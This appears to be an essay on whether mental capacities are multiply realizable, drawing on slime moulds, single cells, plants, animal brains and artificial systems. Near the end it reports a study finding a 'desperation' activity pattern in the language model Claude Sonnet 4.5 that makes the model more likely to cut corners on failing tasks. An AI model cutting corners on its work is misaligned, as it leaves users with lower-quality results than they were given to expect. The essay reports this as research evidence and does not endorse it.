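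A memory also has to affect what happens later. No two networks are identical, so Kramar and Alim could not compare the same network with and without an earlier meal. Instead they compared thick tubes that were already present when new food arrived. Tubes close to the food kept their width, while an even thicker tube far away lost about half its width. This shows that the existing layout affects the response, but the researchers had not observed what made those tubes thick. Flowing water also deepens a channel, which then carries more water, and few people would call that memory. A physicist quoted by Scientific American chose the cautious phrase "something like memory".

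### Learning to ignore a bitter bridge

Habituation is a better candidate for a capacity that slime moulds share with animals, because psychologists had criteria for it before anyone tested a slime mould. It is a decline in the response to a stimulus repeated without consequence. A sea slug, for example, withdraws its gill when touched, but less so after many harmless touches. If the touches stop for long enough, the full response returns.

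Like habituation, tired muscles or dulled senses would weaken the response to a repeated stimulus, and the response would recover with rest. Researchers therefore follow the repeated stimulus with a different one. A tired animal should respond weakly to the new stimulus, whereas a habituated one should respond strongly.

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, applied this procedure to slime moulds. Each mould had to cross a 13-millimetre agar bridge to reach food. The bridge was plain for 200 moulds, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Both substances are bitter and repel the moulds at doses too low to harm them.

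On the first day, moulds facing a plain bridge took about an hour to enter it and another hour to cross. Those facing quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four to cross, along a thin strand that minimised contact with the bridge. Those facing caffeine took almost five hours to enter, then crossed at normal speed. Over five days, both groups came to enter sooner and on a broader front, and the quinine group's crossing time halved.

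On the sixth day, the researchers gave some moulds the other repellent. Moulds used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained moulds did, and vice versa, which rules out general fatigue. After two days of bridges without repellent, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as it had at first, but the caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine recovered only partly.

The swap does not rule out every explanation other than learning. A sensor for quinine could lose sensitivity while a sensor for caffeine did not. Boisseau and colleagues suggest that the change takes place in the sensors, although it lasted from one day to the next, which is long for ordinary sensory adaptation. The mould might also have become tolerant of one substance but not the other. As Quanta Magazine (2018) cautions, organisms can adapt to their surroundings without learning.

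Later work makes tolerance a serious possibility. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, looked for what stores the habituation. The CNRS News article *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* reports that moulds that had crossed salty ground for six days contained ten times as much salt as untrained ones. In a neutral environment, the trained moulds excreted the salt within two days and lost their habituation. When the researchers injected salt into untrained moulds, the moulds behaved like trained ones two hours later.

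The injections are good evidence that the stored salt causes the change in behaviour. They also help explain how an untrained mould can acquire habituation by fusing with a trained one. If the trained mould's fluid carries the salt, fusion would pass it on. But an animal can learn to ignore a smell without keeping the smell inside its body. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, August 2026) presents a mathematical model of the process, so researchers are still working out how it happens.

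### A single cell with several responses

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to algae and sweeps in food with beating hairs called cilia. In 1906 the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when it is repeatedly irritated, it first bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts, and finally detaches and swims off. Researchers who failed to reproduce this in the 1960s used a related species that tends to swim rather than stay attached.

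Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species, squirting plastic beads at the cells. Few cells showed the whole sequence, but the order was clear overall. In all 44 sequences that ended in detachment, the cell contracted before detaching. In 40 of the 44 sequences that included both a contraction and a milder response, the milder response came first.

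Dexter and colleagues describe this as decision-making, because the cell changes its response when similar stimulation continues. They distinguish it from habituation and conditioning. However, they acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to a build-up of sodium azide, a poison in the liquid around the beads. A stronger dose could trigger a stronger response even in a cell with no memory of earlier squirts. The researchers also timed each squirt according to what the cell was doing, which makes it hard to link a response to a particular squirt.

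The choice between contracting again and detaching looked like a coin toss. If a cell detaches with probability p after each contraction, the share still attached after k contractions is (1 − p)ᵏ. In the data, p was 0.50, so about an eighth of the cells would remain after three contractions. Earlier contractions don't affect the next choice in this model, so this part of the behaviour requires no memory.

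Other single cells may keep track of time. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* that an amoeba changes how it moves in anticipation of regularly repeated events, as researchers had previously reported of slime moulds. Anticipation is harder to explain by a build-up of poison, but a cell with internal chemical rhythms might simply synchronise with a regular stimulus.

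### Spaced training in kidney cells

Students remember more from several short study sessions than from a single long one. This spacing effect occurs throughout the animal kingdom. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two lines of human cells grown in dishes, one from a nerve-tissue tumour and the other from embryonic kidney.

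In neurons, a protein called CREB switches on genes that help form long-term memories. The researchers gave their cells an extra gene, under CREB's control, for the protein that makes fireflies glow. They then "trained" the cells with chemicals that activate the same signalling pathways as learning does in sea slugs. Some cells received four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, and others received a single twelve-minute pulse.

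A day later, both cell lines contained more of the firefly protein after the spaced pulses than after the single long pulse. In the tumour cells, four spaced pulses of one chemical raised the protein 391% above its level in untreated cells, whereas one three-minute pulse raised it by 29%. A drug that blocks CREB removed the advantage of spacing.

*Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post about the study, concludes that learning is continuous across all types of cell. That goes further than the experiment, which measured an artificial gene as a stand-in for memory and did not test whether the cells used the change. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, a paper from February 2026, describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation and the spacing effect, so neither seems to need a complex mechanism.

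The study is also poor evidence for multiple realization, even if the kidney cells do remember. Kidney cells and neurons both use CREB and the enzymes that activate it, and both inherited them from the same ancestors. Bickle argues that animals with very different nervous systems form long-term memories through the same molecules, and he could say that kidney cells have part of the same realizer.

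### Can pea plants associate wind with light?

Associative learning is more demanding than habituation, because it links two stimuli. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly preceded food. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported something similar in peas, with light in place of food and the breeze from a fan in place of the sound.

The seedlings grew in Y-shaped tubes in the dark. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew from one arm for an hour before a light came on. The light was in the same arm as the fan for some plants and in the opposite arm for others. On the fourth day there was no light. The plants that were given no fan that day all grew towards the arm where the light had last been. For the rest, the researchers placed the fan so that it predicted light in the other arm, and about two-thirds of these plants grew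 towards that arm.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and had an independent observer score them without knowing how they had been trained. The table gives the number of plants in each comparison of fan and no fan, and the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect.

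| Position of fan and light in training | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Same arm | 23 plants, p = 0.0027 | 121 plants, p = 0.335 |
| Opposite arms | 22 plants, p = 0.0017 | 82 plants, p = 0.387 |

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. Pavlov's method needs a stimulus that reliably produces a response, as food makes dogs salivate, so Gagliano and colleagues were not surprised that Markel found no learning. They suggested that the spacing of the tubes and the darkness of the room might explain the difference between the two studies. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) compared the set-ups and argued that they were too alike to explain it.

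The reply weakens Markel's result as evidence that peas cannot learn. But it doesn't restore confidence in the original result, which came from small groups and depended on plants following the last light without exception. *Debunking a myth*, a sceptical review, adds that nobody had replicated any of the earlier positive findings on associative learning in plants.

In September 2025, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reported that tomato plants exposed to ultrasound and drought together later responded to one as they had to the other. The researchers measured gene activity, not growth, after a single training period. This new claim needs its own replication and does not settle what happened in the peas.

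### How much does cognition require?

The philosopher Pamela Lyon and the biologist Michael Levin think that cognition is much older than nervous systems. For Lyon, it consists of the ways organisms sense, evaluate and respond to their surroundings to survive, so bacteria have it too. In *On Having No Head*, Levin and the plant biologist František Baluška point out that when researchers divided a slime mould in two, the separated halves went on exploring in correlated ways. They take this as a sign of long-term memory. But the correlation alone doesn't show memory, because two clocks set to the same time also stay in step after someone moves them apart.

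Aizawa and the philosopher Fred Adams hold that cognition requires representations, meaning internal states that stand for things and can misrepresent them. Aizawa also objects to identifying cognition with flexible behaviour, because cognition is supposed to help explain such behaviour. He thinks multiple realization is common, but argues that the slime mould may not have cognition at all.

Desert ants show what a representation might add. As Reid and colleagues describe, an ant looking for food keeps track of its steps and turns, so it can head straight home. If an experimenter moves the ant, it walks to where the nest would have been if it hadn't been moved. The ant seems to have an internal state that stands for a distant place, and the move has made that state wrong. *Physarum* can also be misled, by slime from another mould, but it is responding to something it touches. Its tube widths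 are a better candidate for a representation because they last after the food has gone, but nobody has shown that *Physarum* uses them to find a place where food used to be.

Broader definitions avoid this demand but include too much. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in a system's internal state after a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in its response to the same stimulus. A muscle that grows stronger from lifting weights fits that definition. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review from September 2026, discusses whether memory should be defined by nervous systems. It probably shouldn't be, since that definition would rule out memory in slime moulds without an experiment. But Adams and Aizawa's requirement does not mention neurons, so a slime mould could in principle meet it.

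### Habituation under the critics' conditions

Polger and Shapiro's first condition is that one science groups the two cases together. Researchers who study behaviour do class both the sea slug and the slime mould as habituating. However, their standard list of the characteristics of habituation, revised in 2009, has ten items, and Boisseau and colleagues concentrated on the decline of the response, its recovery and its specificity to one stimulus. Another characteristic is that a strong, unrelated stimulus briefly restores the response to the original one. Testing for this in slime moulds would be valuable, because such a stimulus should not restore the response of a cell that has merely filled up with salt.

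The other conditions are easier to meet. *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* explains that in animals with nervous systems, habituation results from neurons releasing less transmitter. Cell biologists would class this mechanism separately from a slime mould's store of absorbed salt. Both mechanisms weaken the organism's response, and they differ from each other far more than either varies among sea slugs or among slime moulds. If the first condition holds, habituation is a clearer case of multiple realization than anything in the comparison of birds and mammals.

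A critic's best reply is to divide habituation into two kinds, learning and physiological tolerance. People who drink coffee every day become less sensitive to caffeine partly because their bodies adjust to it, and we do not say they have learned to ignore it. If the slime mould's habituation is tolerance of this sort, it shares only an outward pattern with the sea slug's. Researchers could test this with light, which also repels slime moulds but which they cannot absorb and store as they do salt. If a mould habituated to light and still avoided quinine, its habituation would be much harder to dismiss as tolerance.

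Even if the test succeeded, habituation would still be a very broad category. The perovskite paper reports the same pattern in a crystal containing samarium, nickel and oxygen. The crystal would meet Pober and Schwitzgebel's standard for a substantially different substrate, which no known animal does, but few psychologists would consider it a subject for psychology. Polger and Shapiro could therefore accept that habituation is multiply realized with little change to their view, which already allows some exceptions. Planning and pain involve much more than a response that fades with repetition, and nobody has found either in an organism without neurons.

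## Are there only a few workable ways to build a mind?

Animals that seem to plan or feel pain have brains with much in common, even where those brains evolved separately. Critics of multiple realizability take this convergence as a sign that few designs work. Defenders cite it too, pointing out that separate lineages have reached the same capacity, and they expect a closer look to reveal different machinery in each. Either side can cite lateral inhibition, which sharpens contrast in the eyes of both horseshoe crabs and mammals. Its presence in both suggests a constraint, but the two eyes use different cells to produce it.

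### Shapiro's argument from convergence

In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) asked what biologists should expect to find if multiple realizability were true. If almost any structure could produce a given mental capacity, knowing that an animal has the capacity would tell us little about its brain. The brains of lineages that evolved the capacity separately should share little beyond what they inherited from a common ancestor.

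Shapiro argued that they share much more. Animals with complex behaviour also tend to have contrast-sharpening circuits, brains divided into specialized modules, and topographic maps, in which neighbouring neurons handle neighbouring points on the retina or the skin. He proposed instead the mental constraint thesis. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007), a review of the book, explains this as the claim that only a few types of brain could give rise to a psychology like ours. Mallatt and Feinberg report that "few" meant a handful, not hundreds or thousands. One of his comparisons was with the bits that oil companies use to drill through rock. Only two types are practical, both rotating and made of diamond or hardened metal, because anything else would cut too slowly or wear out.

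Some constraints come directly from physics. A ball of uniform glass makes a poor lens because it bends light too strongly near its edge, which blurs the image. Fish and octopuses evolved their eyes separately, but both have a ball-shaped lens that avoids the blur by being denser in the middle.

The evolution of similar designs in separate lineages is good evidence against the idea that almost any design would work. It is weaker evidence that only a few would, because selection favours the best available design even when others are adequate. If fifty designs worked and one used slightly less energy, many lineages might end up with that one. Many different versions of the lobster's stomach circuit worked in simulations. Separate lineages also started with similar materials, since they inherited neurons and many signalling molecules from a common ancestor.

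Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, reply that claims about what is possible need evidence too. They argue that if actual cases of multiple realization are hard to find, it should be harder to show that such cases are possible. That is a fair answer to someone who relies on imagined Martians. But the lobster simulations are evidence about what would work, and they suggest that for some simple functions there are far more workable designs than animals use.

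### Why brains have modules

Shapiro's explanation for modules starts with the fibres that carry neurons' signals. These fibres take energy to grow and run, so selection favours brains that need less fibre in total.

Suppose that 100 neurons each connect to 10 others, and that connected neurons are 5 millimetres apart on average. The brain needs 100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000 millimetres of fibre. Now group the neurons so that nine of each neuron's connections are only 0.5 millimetres long and the tenth is still 5 millimetres. The total falls to 100 × (9 × 0.5 + 5) = 950 millimetres, less than a fifth of the original length. This saving requires most of each neuron's connections to be within its own group, so selection to save fibre also favours dividing the work among groups that exchange only brief summaries. Topographic maps save fibre in the same way. A circuit that compares neighbouring points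 in a scene needs only short connections if neighbouring neurons handle those points.

Mallatt and Feinberg cite computer simulations in which modules, with smaller modules inside them, evolve when connections are penalized. Evolution can also alter one module without disrupting the rest, and a hierarchy of modules helps keep activity from either dying out or spreading through the whole network.

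The argument for why separately evolved brains would have modules does not depend on what the modules contain. A shoe factory and a radio factory may both place consecutive machines side by side so that materials are carried a shorter distance. Modular layout is therefore a point of convergence, but we can infer little from it about whether two brains produce memory or pain in the same way.

### From a handful to one

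Three positions are easy to confuse here:

| Position | Physical realizers of a typical mental kind | Identity of mental and neural kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted multiple realizability | Very many | None |
| Mental constraint thesis | A handful | Possible only for kinds with a single realizer |
| Modest identity theory | Often one, sometimes more | True of some kinds, not of others |

The mental constraint thesis does not rescue the identity theory that Putnam attacked. Pain can't be identical to any one of its realizers, whether it has three or three thousand. The number does matter to Jaegwon Kim's proposal to reduce psychology separately for each kind of creature, since scientists could manage three sciences of pain, but three thousand would amount to little more than a list.

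In their 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro reached the modest identity theory by adding a claim about complexity. As Mallatt and Feinberg reconstruct it, the more complex a function is, the more it constrains the mechanism that performs it, so separately evolved brains should perform complex psychological functions in very similar ways. This is plausible but not obvious, because a mechanism with more parts can also be put together in more ways.

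The modest theory allows exceptions, so evidence against it would have to show that most of the kinds psychologists study are exceptions. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, call natural cases of multiple realization "relatively uncommon", but nobody has counted them across a representative list of capacities.

### Three origins of consciousness

Mallatt and Feinberg apply the mental constraint thesis to consciousness, which Shapiro had left out because of its subjective side. They mean consciousness in a minimal sense: having any experience at all, such as seeing a scene or feeling bad, whether or not the animal reflects on it. They credit an animal with it on two grounds:

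- Its nervous system builds detailed representations of the world from several senses, using topographic maps.
- It can learn elaborate new behaviour from rewards and punishments.

By these criteria, all vertebrates, all arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and all cephalopods are conscious, and no other animals are. On their account, the last common ancestor of the three groups had no brain, so consciousness must have evolved three times. They list many features that the groups share, including image-forming eyes, large brain regions for memory, selective attention and ways of marking things as good or bad. They conclude that consciousness has several realizers but that shared constraints keep the number small, a view they call constrained multiple realizability.

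The count depends on the criteria. Someone who agrees with Key and Brown that octopuses feel no pain may doubt that cephalopods belong on the list, and a less demanding criterion than detailed maps would probably add more groups. The criteria also guarantee part of the convergence. Mallatt and Feinberg include topographic maps among the shared features, but their criteria would have excluded any animal without such maps. Features that the criteria don't mention are better evidence of convergence, such as the pathway from the eye to the brain's visual centres, which is remarkably similar in arthropods and vertebrates.

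Even if consciousness evolved three times, it need not have three realizers. Separate lineages can evolve the same mechanism, and a single lineage can evolve several, as may have happened when octopuses and cuttlefish came to store memories in different connections. A small number of origins also doesn't show that few designs would work. Powered flight has evolved only four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but engineers have built flying machines of many other designs.

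Mallatt and Feinberg also accuse Polger and Shapiro of treating "very similar" mechanisms as identical. But an identity theory requires two mechanisms to be of the same kind, not to match in every detail. No two human brains match in every detail, and two glasses of water can contain different proportions of heavy hydrogen. Still, the objection reveals a gap in the argument from constraints. Similarity comes in degrees, so showing that constraints make two brains similar does not show that they are similar enough to count as one kind.

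### Are the constraints physical?

Weiskopf accepts that brains evolve under constraints but argues that many of these are functional or organizational. They concern what a part must do or how parts must be arranged, and different physical mechanisms can meet them. For example, lateral inhibition occurs in both human vision and human touch, but the neurons that carry it out for touch are in the brainstem and differ in shape and physiology from those in the retina. Engineers have also built it into silicon chips that respond to patterns of light much as a retina does. Weiskopf thinks topographic maps can likewise be made of different parts.

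The lenses of fish and octopuses fit this reply. Physics requires both to be denser in the middle, but it doesn't determine the material, and the two lenses get their density from unrelated proteins.

A critic can answer that organization is physical too. The positions and connections of neurons are anatomical facts, which is why Polger and Shapiro treat the circuit shared by birds and mammals as a neural kind. Weiskopf replies that it begs the question to call two mechanisms physically alike just because both meet the same specification. His objection holds when the specification only describes a job, such as "makes active cells dampen their neighbours", but it is weaker when the specification describes the wiring, because neuroscientists can check the wiring without knowing what the circuit is for.

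Weiskopf also observes that the more detailed a description is, the fewer mechanisms fit it. Many mechanisms could serve as a memory store, but far fewer could match a complete account of how a particular store works. Shapiro's handful may therefore be the right number for a detailed description of human memory but much too small for memory in general.

### One formula, several mechanisms

Divisive normalization, the computation that seems to limit working memory in crows and monkeys, is a well-studied example of a shared specification. In a common form, the response R of neuron j is

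Rⱼ = γDⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + ΣDₖⁿ)

Here Dⱼ is the input that drives neuron j, and the sum adds up the inputs to a pool of neurons that includes j. The constant γ sets the maximum response, σ sets how much input it takes for the response to level off, and n sets how much more weight large inputs get than small ones.

In a pool of two neurons with γ = 100, σ = 10 and n = 2, inputs of 10 and 20 produce responses of about 17 and 67 spikes per second. If the picture's contrast doubles and the inputs rise to 20 and 40, the responses rise only to about 19 and 76. The second neuron still fires four times as fast as the first, so the pair signals the same pattern at either contrast without exceeding its limit. The neurons also suppress each other. With no input to the second neuron, an input of 10 would make the first fire at 50 spikes per second instead of 17.

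Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, recounts how neuroscientists' view of the normalization formula changed. David Heeger introduced it in 1992 to explain why a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a vertical bar responds less when a horizontal bar crosses it. Two years later, Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed a mechanism based on inhibition. But a drug that blocks inhibition did not abolish the effect in the visual cortex, whereas blocking inhibition greatly weakens normalization in the fruit fly's sense of smell. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger called normalization a "canonical neural computation", one that brains use repeatedly but carry out by different mechanisms. Louie and Glimcher (2019) likewise conclude that evolution has conserved the form of the computation, not its biological implementation. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal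 Cognition* (2026) lists normalization in the processing of motion, the combination of different senses and the coding of rewards.

Chirimuuta uses normalization to argue against philosophers who think that a model of the brain explains more when it includes more mechanical detail. Adding the details of the fly's synapses would hide what flies and cats have in common. She explains why both normalize by appealing to efficient coding. Nearby points in a natural scene tend to be alike, so neurons that respond to them carry some of the same information. Simulations showed that normalization reduces this overlap, which lets the same number of neurons carry more information. The explanation also predicts that animals that saw scenes with other regularities should normalize differently.

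Chirimuuta claims less than Fodor did. She calls normalization multiply realized in a weaker sense than the functionalist's, because she is comparing neural circuits, not brains made of entirely different materials. She also grants that biophysics loosely constrains which computations neurons can perform. On this view, brains may converge on a few useful computations, which would support Shapiro, and still have several mechanisms for carrying out each one, which would support Weiskopf.

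Normalization is not a mental state, however. It occurs in the retina, which is not thought to have beliefs or pains, so it gives Polger and Shapiro no reason to abandon the identities they defend. The formula also has three adjustable constants, which help it fit many different response curves. Chirimuuta has become warier of such models. According to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Chirimuuta's later book *The Brain Abstracted* warns against taking the results of simplification literally. If circuits seem to share a computation partly because modellers leave out the same details, the shared formula is weaker evidence that the circuits belong to the same kind.

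Whether two functions count as the same computation depends on how closely one has to approximate the other. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* notes that normalization can approximate softmax, a function that artificial networks use to choose among options. But softmax raises the number e to the power of each input, while neurons seem to raise the input itself to a power. Adding the same amount to every input therefore leaves the output of softmax unchanged but alters the result of normalization.

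### A dispute about facts or about a boundary?

Mallatt and Feinberg suspect that their disagreement with Polger and Shapiro may be "merely semantic hair-splitting", since both sides reject unrestricted multiple realizability and accept some genuine cases. They are partly right, because both sides could know every connection in a crow's brain and still disagree about whether it was similar enough to a monkey's.

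The number of realizers also depends on the level at which they are counted. Mallatt and Feinberg considered whether there are more realizers at lower levels and found examples for and against. Animal neurons typically fire by letting in sodium, while plant cells can produce electrical pulses by letting in calcium. But all animals share the same genetic code. Mallatt and Feinberg attribute such shared features to strong selection. Common ancestry explains the shared code at least as well, so the shared code is poor evidence that only one code would work.

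Classifications have to support predictions, so the choice of boundary between kinds is not arbitrary. A drug that blocks inhibition affects normalization differently in flies and in cats, which gives a pharmacologist good reason to classify the two mechanisms separately, while a theorist who wants to know why sensory neurons adjust to their neighbours has good reason to group them together. Once the purpose is fixed, experiments can show whether findings about one animal carry over to the other. For an identity theorist, the relevant classification is the one neuroscientists would use if they were not trying to match it to psychology. By that standard, normalization has at least two realizers. The standard can't yet be applied to pain in octopuses, because nobody knows which circuits produce it.

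Less depends on the answer than Fodor thought. He used multiple realization to explain why psychology is a science in its own right. Polger and Shapiro argue that a science only needs to provide causal explanations, which identify what makes a difference to what. A psychologist who shows that a longer delay makes jays forget has given such an explanation, whether jay memory has one realizer or several. They add that even if minds were abstract computations, this would not explain why there are separate sciences of weather and rocks.

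## What do animal brains show about minds in artificial hardware?

Putnam expected the argument from animals to apply to machines too. If an octopus can be hungry with a brain quite unlike ours, hunger does not seem to need a particular kind of brain, and perhaps it does not need a brain at all. Whether this follows depends on whether the claim is that a machine produces the same results as a thinking person, shares a cognitive kind such as working memory with people or other animals, or is conscious. A computer could produce the same results without sharing a cognitive kind, which would require reaching them by a process of the same psychological type. It could also produce them without being conscious, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that computer.

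### Getting the answer and thinking

The claim about results is no longer in doubt. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

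A proof is equally valid whoever or whatever finds it, so we can learn little about the process behind it from the proof alone. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes this point about problem-solving in general. Cao argues that people confuse the output with the process when they conclude that problem-solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. A chess computer can announce its move with a voice, with pixels or by pushing the piece, and its opponent can understand all of these. This shows that the announcement can take many forms, but not how many kinds of mechanism could choose a move the way a person does.

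To show that an AI system and a mathematician reason in the same way, researchers would need the kind of evidence they look for in crows and pigeons, such as similar mistakes and limits.

### Silicon retinas and artificial number neurons

Cao is more optimistic about narrow capacities, because fewer properties of the brain matter to them. One example is the retina's sharpening of contrast. In 1988 the engineers Carver Mead and Misha Mahowald described a silicon retina, a chip in which each light sensor connects to a grid of resistors. The grid spreads the sensors' signals to produce a local average of the brightness, which the chip subtracts from each sensor's signal.

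Suppose that eight sensors in a row receive 10, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16 and 16 units of light, and that each sensor's output is its own reading minus the average for that sensor and its two neighbours. The third sensor's output is 10 − 10.67, or −0.67, and the sixth sensor's is 16 − 15.33, or 0.67. The other outputs are zero if the light stays constant beyond each end of the row. The chip therefore marks the two ends of the gradient, which is where people see Mach bands.

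The chip's resistor grid does the job of the horizontal cells in a mammal's retina. The horseshoe crab's eye has no such cells, so in this respect the chip is more like our eyes than the crab's eye is, even though the crab's eye contains neurons and the chip does not. This is awkward for critics of multiple realizability such as Polger and Shapiro. They count the sensory circuits of birds and mammals as one kind because the circuits match, so they need a further reason to exclude a chip whose circuit also matches. If they include it, the kind is no longer specifically neural.

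Artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, are a less straightforward example. In 2019 Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder, whose group also recorded from the crows, trained a network to sort photographs by what they showed. Although they had not trained it to judge number, nearly a tenth of the units in its final layer responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, and their tuning resembled that of neurons in monkeys.

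Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu objected in 2020 that the researchers had used too few displays to test so many units, and that the same analysis could find number units in an untrained network. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported that untrained networks do contain such units, and explained how they could arise. Some units respond more as the number of dots rises, while others respond less. Suppose one unit's responses to one, two, three, four and five dots are 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7, and another's are 7, 7, 6, 4 and 0. A unit that adds them will respond with 7, 11, 12, 11 and 7, so its strongest response will be to three dots.

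If random connections can produce number tuning, finding it in a crow, a monkey and a network is weak evidence that all of them judge number in the same way. An untrained network doesn't use its number units to judge anything. Researchers would have to show that a trained network relies on these units. They could switch the units off and see whether the network makes more mistakes, a test that is much easier to run in a network than in a crow.

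Cao also cites Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo's comparisons of object-recognition networks with the visual cortex of monkeys. The better a network recognized objects, the better it tended to predict the responses of the monkeys' neurons. This looks like the convergence that Shapiro expects among animals, extended to systems that run on silicon, since the demands of the task lead different systems to represent objects in similar ways.

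Similarities between people and language models are harder to interpret. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that found patterns of activity corresponding to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. A pattern for desperation becomes active when the model's approach to a task is failing, and it makes the model more likely to cut corners, while a pattern for calm supports careful work. Functionalists define mental states by causes and effects of this sort.

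However, the model learned these patterns from human writing. Sungsu Kim argued that only traits that evolved independently can test multiple realizability. By that standard, a network trained on photographs is a better test than one trained on people's descriptions of their own feelings. Desperation in people also has causes and effects in the body that the model lacks. Psychologists would have to decide whether these bodily causes and effects are part of what desperation is or only part of how it appears in humans.

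### Does it help that brains compute?

A quicker argument that machines can have minds is that brains compute, and the same computation can run on machines made of very different materials, so minds can too. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro say this argument takes too much for granted, but they suspect it is a large part of why most philosophers still accept multiple realizability after decades of objections.

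One problem is that describing a process as a computation does not make the thing that carries it out a computer. One could describe digestion as a function with undigested food as input and digested food as output, but stomachs are not computers. Neuroscientists often use "computation" loosely, to mean whatever happens in the brain that explains behaviour.

A second problem is that "abstract" has two meanings. A program can be abstract in the way a number is. Turing's original machine, for example, has unlimited memory, which no physical device has. A brain state can't be identical to a mathematical object, but that would be true even if the object had only one possible realizer. A description can also be abstract because it leaves out details. "The stuff that fills the oceans" leaves out the chemistry, but this doesn't mean that something other than H2O could be water. Similarly, when neuroscientists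 leave out the details of neurons, they don't show that anything else could replace neurons.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers a more careful version of the argument. He holds that computation is medium-independent, meaning that it depends on certain differences in a signal, such as how often a neuron fires, but not on the signal's other physical properties. If so, any material that can vary in the right way should be able to compute. Polger and Shapiro reply that if "medium-independent" means "realizable in many materials", the argument is circular. If it means only that some physical properties matter and others do not, it applies to almost everything. A ball's colour does not affect how fast it rolls down a slope, for example, but nobody concludes that rolling is a computation.

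These objections defeat the quick argument, but they don't show that the brain's computations have only one realizer. Although leaving out details can't create a second realizer, it can reveal one that already exists. For example, the description "a machine that adds" fits both machines with gears and machines with transistors, which work differently. Whether remembering is more like adding, which has several realizers, or being water, which has only one, depends on which properties of neurons contribute to it.

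Polger and Shapiro also dispute Fodor's use of Gresham's law to show that economists can ignore what money is made of. The law originally concerned coins that had lost some of their gold or silver, through wear or because someone had shaved the edges, so the metal mattered. Fodor could answer that the law applies equally to gold and silver, because it depends on the gap between a coin's face value and the value of its metal. The example then supports a middle position, in which a law holds across several materials but not all.

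### What all animal brains have in common

Birds, mammals and octopuses differ in the architecture of their brains, and some animals also differ in which transmitters they use for which job. But all these brains consist of living cells that signal by moving ions through channels in their membranes and sustain themselves through metabolism. Slime moulds have no neurons, but they are also alive. If octopuses and humans both feel pain, the arrangement of the cells may matter little to pain while the cells themselves are essential. A survey of wooden boats would show that boats can have many shapes, but not whether they can be made of steel. The evidence from animals likewise counts neither for nor against conscious computers.

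The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, draws almost the opposite lesson from Putnam's. He notes that animals with and without a cortex seem to pay attention, sleep and wake. He suspects that the way nervous systems work in general makes this possible. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons across synapses, but their electrical activity also forms rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. Computers have something like this signaling but, as far as Godfrey-Smith knows, nothing like these rhythms.

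Part of his evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains have roughly 200,000 neurons. In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, each flickering at a different rate. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and the timing of a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second matched that object's flicker. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the rhythm tended to match the smaller object's flicker instead.

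Godfrey-Smith proposes that such rhythms help explain why an experience combines sights, sounds, mood and bodily feelings into a whole, since anything that affects a brain-wide pattern affects all of it. The fly experiment supports a link between rhythms and attention, but it doesn't show that the flies experienced anything. The philosopher Ned Block has raised another difficulty. Electric lights and screens constantly expose people to flicker that can affect the brain's rhythms, yet the flicker has no obvious effect on experience, which is odd if these rhythms matter so much to consciousness. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and doesn't answer it.

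Block himself suggests that consciousness may depend on how neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Chandaria and colleagues describe his evidence from comb jellies, which have an almost entirely electrical nerve net at one stage of life. The comb jelly lineage has produced no animal that seems a likely candidate for consciousness, while lineages with chemical synapses have produced several. But comb jellies differ from octopuses and mammals in many other ways, and a single lineage can't show which difference matters. Godfrey-Smith points out that chemical synapses also make it easier for experience to change the connections between neurons. If animals needed chemical signals mainly to learn, a machine that learns in another way may not need them.

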